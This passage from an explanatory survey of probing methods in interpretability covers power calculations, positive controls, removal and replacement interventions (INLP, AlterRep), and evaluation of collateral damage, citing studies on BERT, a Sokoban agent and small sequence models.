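where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The terms cover pairs in which both sentences are marked, one is marked, and neither is marked. With α = 0.3 and a very large s, they are 0.09, 0.42 and 0.245, which add up to 0.755. If the assumptions hold, no probe of any kind can do better.

The detection threshold follows from comparing this maximum with chance variation:

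1. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUROC on n held-out sentences, half from each class, has a standard deviation of about 1/√(3n). For n = 300, this is 0.033.
2. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and 80 per cent power needs the true AUROC to be 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.49 standard deviations above 0.5 (the sum before rounding), or about 0.583.
3. The threshold α* is the share of marked sentences at which the highest possible AUROC reaches that value.

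For weak signals, this gives approximately

α* = 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n),

where z₁ and z₂ are the 1.64 and 0.84 from step 2. Take s = 1, for which the AUROC would be 0.76 if every sentence were marked. With 300 test sentences, at least 29 per cent must be marked. If only 10 per cent are, the study needs about 2,600 test sentences. Below the threshold, a null result should be reported as "underpowered", not "unbiased".

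The short formula gives too low a threshold for the models that Hai and Li tested, because their values of s ranged from about 8 to 40. For s = 8 and 300 sentences, it gives 4 per cent, but the full expression gives 9 per cent. Hai and Li note that above about s = 6 the threshold hardly depends on s, because the probe has nothing to detect in a sentence without a marker.

Real probes also need more data than the formula suggests, because they must learn the right direction from examples. On artificial data with a known s, the share of marked sentences had to be 2 to 2.5 times the threshold. Cross-validation increases the required sample further because it makes the AUROC more variable. When Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, the AUROC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the theory predicts, so they allowed for a factor of 1.4, which nearly doubles the required sample. If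 they had treated five repeats on the same data as independent, 22 to 32 per cent of their tests on noise would have been false alarms, instead of 5 per cent.

The same requirement applies outside probing. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of language models that train on their own output, calculates that one comparison needs about 249 events in each group. A proposed set of problems would supply only 60 to 90, so the paper rejects the set in advance as uninformative.

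### Positive controls

A power calculation relies on assumptions about the data, while a positive control tests the actual probe on a property that the representation is known to contain. Suppose a probe predicts from a robot's memory vector whether a door is locked, and it gets an AUROC of 0.52 on 300 test vectors, each from a different episode. With a margin of error of about 0.065, the true value could be as high as 0.585.

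The researcher could first probe for something the memory certainly contains, such as the action the robot has just received as input. If that probe also fails, the procedure is probably broken, perhaps because the labels are misaligned with the vectors by one step. If it succeeds, the procedure at least works for easy properties, as it did for Hai and Li's fully marked sentences.

To test sensitivity, the researcher can plant a weak signal of known strength, the control that the failure probes lacked:

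1. Toss a coin for each episode, in the training data as well as the test data, to give it an artificial label.
2. Pick a random direction and shift each vector slightly forwards or backwards along it, depending on the label. For a highest possible AUROC of 0.60, the shift should make s = 0.36, because Φ(0.36/√2) = 0.60.
3. Train and score the probe exactly as for the lock, including any choice of layer.
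4. Repeat this 100 times with new coin tosses and directions, and count how often the probe finds the signal.

With 300 test vectors, a perfect scoring rule fixed in advance would detect this signal about 91 per cent of the time. If the trained probe also detects it in about 90 of the 100 trials, it would probably have detected a linear lock signal of that strength, so its failure to find one is evidence against such a signal. If the probe detects it in only 30 trials, the lock result is very weak evidence. Since the test set is large enough, the shortfall from 91 also shows that the probe needs more training data.

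A planted linear signal doesn't test whether the probe could find a nonlinear one. To test that, the researcher can shift the vectors along two directions and make the label depend on whether the shifts match. In the blind-agent study, the map decoder worked on blind agents' memories, so it can find some maps, but it might similarly miss a map that sighted agents store in another form.

Negative controls need checking too. Hai and Li's "neutral" sentences named occupations without mentioning gender, but a probe trained only on sentences about men and women could still tell stereotypically male occupations from stereotypically female ones in these sentences, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. A probe trained directly on the neutral sentences scored 1.000, but this is weaker evidence because the probe could have memorised the occupations. There were only 16, and the split apparently allowed the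 same occupation to appear in both training and test sentences with different wording.

### Which probe for which claim

To show that a property is decodable, a researcher should start with a linear probe and add power in small steps, reporting the usable information for each family of probes. The most accurate probe that the data can support gives the best lower bound on the information and is also the right choice for a monitor. To claim that the property isn't decodable, the researcher should specify the layer, the moment and the family of probes, and report the weakest planted signal that the probe reliably detected.

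To claim that training made a property decodable, a researcher needs to run the same range of probes on the trained network and on an untrained one. Accuracy is a poor measure for this comparison because, with plenty of data, probes can score nearly as well on the untrained network as on the trained one. Description length is a better measure, and full learning curves show whether the networks' ranking depends on the amount of data. If the researcher can't justify one level of probe complexity, plotting performance against complexity for both networks will show whether the choice affects the result.

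A linear probe is the best starting point for testing whether a network uses a property, because it identifies a specific direction along which the researcher can then change the representation. A more powerful probe may rely on a combination of features that no later layer computes. But a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the network ignores the property, since later layers can use nonlinear encodings of it.

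## Testing whether the system uses what the probe reads

A system can represent a property without using it. To test whether it uses the property, researchers have to either change the training task so that the property can't help, or change the representation and see whether the system's behaviour changes.

### Properties that can't help with the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a property was useless for the task, then probed for that property. The task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data from MultiNLI, a set of about 393,000 sentence pairs. For the tense experiment, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it couldn't help predict the answer. They made two similar sets, one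 with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of pairs from the full data.

They then trained probes on sentences with both values of each property. No word that reveals the property appeared in both the training and test sets, so memorising such words would not have helped. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one design, which averages the outputs of a bidirectional LSTM. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

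| Property | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In all four designs, keeping the property constant lowered accuracy by no more than 2.7 points. Most of the information about tense came from the word vectors, which were pretrained on ordinary text. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense was 63.8 per cent if tense varied in training and 63.1 if it didn't.

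The filter wasn't perfect, since the automatic tense labels matched the standard ones for only 89 per cent of sentences. Ravichander and colleagues also ran an artificial version of the experiment to study when networks encode properties they don't need. They trained a network to compare the first letters of two strings of a's and b's, and inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although the task didn't require it. Networks with smaller representations kept less of this information.

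These results show that a high probe score is no evidence that the task required the property. But a network may still use a property that its task doesn't require. For example, a network trained only on past-tense sentences might respond differently to a present-tense one, and only an intervention could show this.

### Removing properties from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well it could still predict words. They used iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

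1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For one direction w of length 1, this means replacing each vector h with h − (h·w)w, which makes every vector's value along w zero.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors, remove its directions too, and repeat until the probe is within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output step and score its predictions.

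Removing many directions might harm the predictions whatever those directions encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's original accuracy was 94 per cent because it could see the words it was predicting. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

| Property | Directions removed | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
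|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name | 133 | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 58.5 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered performance by 32 points, compared with 4 for random directions. This is good evidence that BERT's output step depends on something in the directions removed. The starts and ends of phrases were easy to decode, but removing them did not lower performance, at least in this layer and for this task. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, removing random directions lowered performance by 0.3 points and removing phrase starts by 0.8. Removing them from certain middle layers also lowered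 performance somewhat, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier in its processing.

Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations matter for word prediction too, but their evidence is weak. They removed 738 of the vector's 768 directions, but removing 738 random directions harmed prediction almost as much. For hidden words, accuracy was 4.67 per cent after either removal, which by their own rule is no evidence that the system uses grammatical relations.

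A further control gave the removed property back. The researchers attached a vector for the correct label to each altered vector and retrained the output step. Accuracy rose to 97.3 per cent for the 12 parts of speech, but only to 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so that removal had destroyed other information as well. (The retraining and the extra label add 3 to 4 points even when nothing is missing.)

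Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, found a similar mismatch in four image classifiers. They sorted each layer's units into 16 equal-sized groups by their overall activity and by how much more they responded to one class of image than to others. Some of the best groups for decoding a class responded much less to it than to other classes, and switching these units off did not affect the network's ability to recognise the class.

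### What removal and replacement can show

Removal makes a property's value unavailable, while replacement changes it to another value. Suppose one entry in a robot's memory is 1 when a door is locked and −1 when it is unlocked. Removal sets the entry to 0. If the robot uses the entry, its choice of route should get worse, but we can't predict how. Replacement could change 1 to −1 in front of a locked door, and the robot should then try to go through. General damage to the robot's memory is unlikely to produce this particular mistake, so replacement is the more informative test.

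*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) contrasts the two approaches. Its replacement method, AlterRep, finds directions with INLP and moves each vector to the other side of the probes' boundaries.

Removal can also produce vectors that would never occur in the system's normal use. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* that a sentence about a "boy" can be changed to one about "boys", but no English sentence corresponds to a subject whose number has been erased.

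| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Removal does more harm than a matched random removal | The system depends on something in the removed directions | Whether this is the property or something correlated with it |
| Removal does no harm | The system can do this task without those directions | Whether it uses another copy of the property |
| Replacement causes the predicted change | The system responds to this part of the representation as it would to the property | How much it relies on this part in normal operation |
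| Replacement changes nothing | The system ignored this particular change | Whether the change was too small, or another copy overrode it |

### Changing a Sokoban agent's plan

Bush and colleagues used replacement to test whether their Sokoban agent follows the plan that their probes decode. Besides the probes for box pushes, they had trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto each square. Each linear probe has a vector w of 32 numbers for each label: up, down, left, right and never. To make the agent represent a label at a square, the researchers added that label's vector to the agent's activations g there:

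g′ = g + w.

The researchers designed levels that the agent could solve by a short route or a long one. In one set, the routes were the agent's paths to the boxes, and in the other they were paths for pushing the last box. The agent normally chose the short route. At every step, the researchers added the "never" vector to the squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had set off along it.

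An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Each set had 200 levels, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. The control interventions added vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length. The table gives the percentage of interventions that succeeded.

| Layer | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random vectors |
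|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The probes' vectors did much better than the random ones, especially in the third layer. But the random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because any large disturbance on the short route can steer the agent away from it. The random vectors' success rate on the agent's path also had a standard deviation of 33 to 38 points across only five sets, so a few unusual draws could have changed the averages a lot.

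General damage to the agent can't easily explain the successes, because a damaged agent would probably fail to solve the puzzle. In the example levels, the probes also decoded a new plan that followed the long route, although the researchers had added a direction only at the start of that route. The agent seems to have worked out the rest of the plan from there.

In another experiment, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent always pushed a box into the mouth of a corridor and so cut itself off from another box. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box out of the way, enabled the agent to solve levels that it otherwise failed. This is strong evidence that the plan affects behaviour, because a random disturbance rarely improves performance. However, in the second layer, the vector for pushing the box did no better than random vectors.

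The agent kept to its usual plan when the researchers scaled the vectors down too far. Scaling them up too far also made the intervention less successful, probably because the activations no longer resembled any the agent had encountered in training.

### Matching the size of random changes

Random controls differ in what they hold equal. Elazar and colleagues matched the number of directions removed, and Bush and colleagues matched the length of the added vectors. Truong (2026) notes in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* that the first control accounts only for the number of dimensions removed. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and removing a high-variance direction changes the activations more.

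*Refit the Probe* therefore includes random directions along which the activations vary about as much as along the probe's direction, to within 20 per cent. It measures harm as the share of above-chance accuracy that the network loses:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance).

Removing one of these matched directions caused a loss of at most 0.4 per cent in each of the 32 cases. When removing the probe's direction caused a much larger loss, the amount of variation could not explain the difference.

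The same comparison can reveal an intervention that barely changes the representation. In a pretrained version of Mamba, a recurrent alternative to the transformer, activations varied no more along the direction found by probing for whether the number of ones was odd or even than along a random direction. Removing that direction reduced accuracy by 0.02 per cent, which doesn't show whether the network uses the property.

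Hayne and colleagues' results have a related weakness. The groups of units that did the most harm when switched off were both highly selective for the class and highly active. Zeroing a very active unit is a larger change than zeroing a less active one, so some of the harm may come from the size of the change.

### Measuring collateral damage

An intervention may also change properties that the researcher meant to leave alone. Canby and colleagues measured this in BERT, using sentences such as "The boy with the keys locks the door" with the verb hidden. They tried to change the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") in BERT's vectors without changing that of the noun nearer the verb ("keys"). They checked the altered vectors with separate validation probes, trained on different data in which the two nouns' numbers were unrelated.

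Completeness measures whether the target property changed as intended. After a replacement, it is the probability that the validation probe gives to the new value. After a removal, the goal is a probability of 0.5 for each value, and completeness falls from 1 to 0 as the probe moves from 0.5 to certainty. Preservation measures how little the probe's output for the other property changed. (Canby and colleagues call this "selectivity", but it is unrelated to selectivity on a control task.) Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CP/(C + P). These are the scores in the last layer, at each method's most reliable strength:

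| Method | Type | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear replacement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear replacement | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

FGSM changes the vector in whichever way most reduces a nonlinear probe's error in predicting the new value. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful interventions may do more collateral damage, which fits FGSM's low preservation. But this depends on the layer, since nonlinear replacements were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep was best only in the last three. BERT originally chose the right form of the verb 98.6 per cent of the time, but at most strengths AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time.

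Canby and colleagues conclude that removal is far less reliable than replacement, but their measure may understate how well removal works. Suppose that after a removal the validation probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence, whether the subject was singular or plural. Its output carries no information about number, but completeness is only 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2. The validation probes could easily behave this way because they were never trained on vectors that don't encode number. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation too, but they attribute the poor results to the idea of erasing a property rather than to their measure.

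### Retraining the probe after removal

Training a new probe on the altered vectors can show whether the property is still decodable. *Refit the Probe* (June 2026) argues that researchers need this check because deleting one direction usually leaves the information intact. In its example, a network stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can use the second copy. Although the property is still available, the network's performance collapses if its later layers use the first copy and doesn't change if they use the second.

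The experiments used several kinds of small network on three artificial tasks, including the odd-or-even and nested-bracket tasks. After one direction was deleted, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. On the bracket task, deleting the direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by close to a third, but the new probes were as accurate as the original ones.

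*Refit the Probe* correctly concludes that neither a large loss nor a tiny one can show whether a network needs the property. But a large loss can still be evidence that the network uses it. If deleting matched random directions does no harm, the later layers must depend on something in the deleted direction, even if a new probe could find the same information elsewhere. Canby and colleagues similarly argue that the question is what the existing network uses, not what further training could teach it to use. Retraining the probe is therefore most important when a deletion does little harm.

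To test need, *Refit the Probe* uses INLP to delete directions until no linear probe beats chance or the number reaches a limit, and compares this with deleting equally many random directions. These are some of the results for networks with 128 dimensions per layer, as average percentages of above-chance accuracy lost:

| Task | Network | Directions deleted | Loss from probe directions | Loss from random directions |
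|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | Transformer | 96 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| Odd or even | Mamba | 72 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Nested brackets | Transformer | 32 | 82.9 | 3.8 |
| Nested brackets | Transformer | 100 | 93.2 | 58.6 |
| Nested brackets | LSTM | 32 | 57.1 | 28.1 |

On the odd-or-even task, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9 per cent, which could have led a researcher to conclude that the networks didn't use the property. Deleting the larger set of directions reversed this conclusion for most networks. One Mamba run was an exception. After 23 directions were deleted, a new probe scored 51.4 per cent, about chance, but the network performed as well as before. So the property had been decodable in that layer, but the network could do the task without the property being linearly decodable there.

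A large drop in the network's accuracy doesn't guarantee that the deletion was complete. For an LSTM on the odd-or-even task, deleting 100 directions removed 96.5 per cent of the network's above-chance accuracy, but new probes still averaged 86 per cent. Studies should therefore report the new probe's score beside the drop in the network's accuracy.

A property may remain even when a new probe scores at chance, because INLP removes only what linear probes can find. For example, it could miss a lock state that depends on whether two entries of a robot's memory match, because no linear probe can fully separate matches from mismatches. Later layers can also make a removed property linearly decodable again. When Elazar and colleagues removed the 12 parts of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 6 to 13 points below normal. A harmless removal is therefore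 stronger evidence that the system doesn't use the property if new probes fail on the later layers too.

Researchers who intervene only in the layer where a probe scores highest could miss the layers where the system depends most on the property. In Pythia-160M, a small language model retrained on the bracket task, the probe did best in the last layer, but deleting its direction harmed performance most four layers earlier, reducing it by 30 percentage points.
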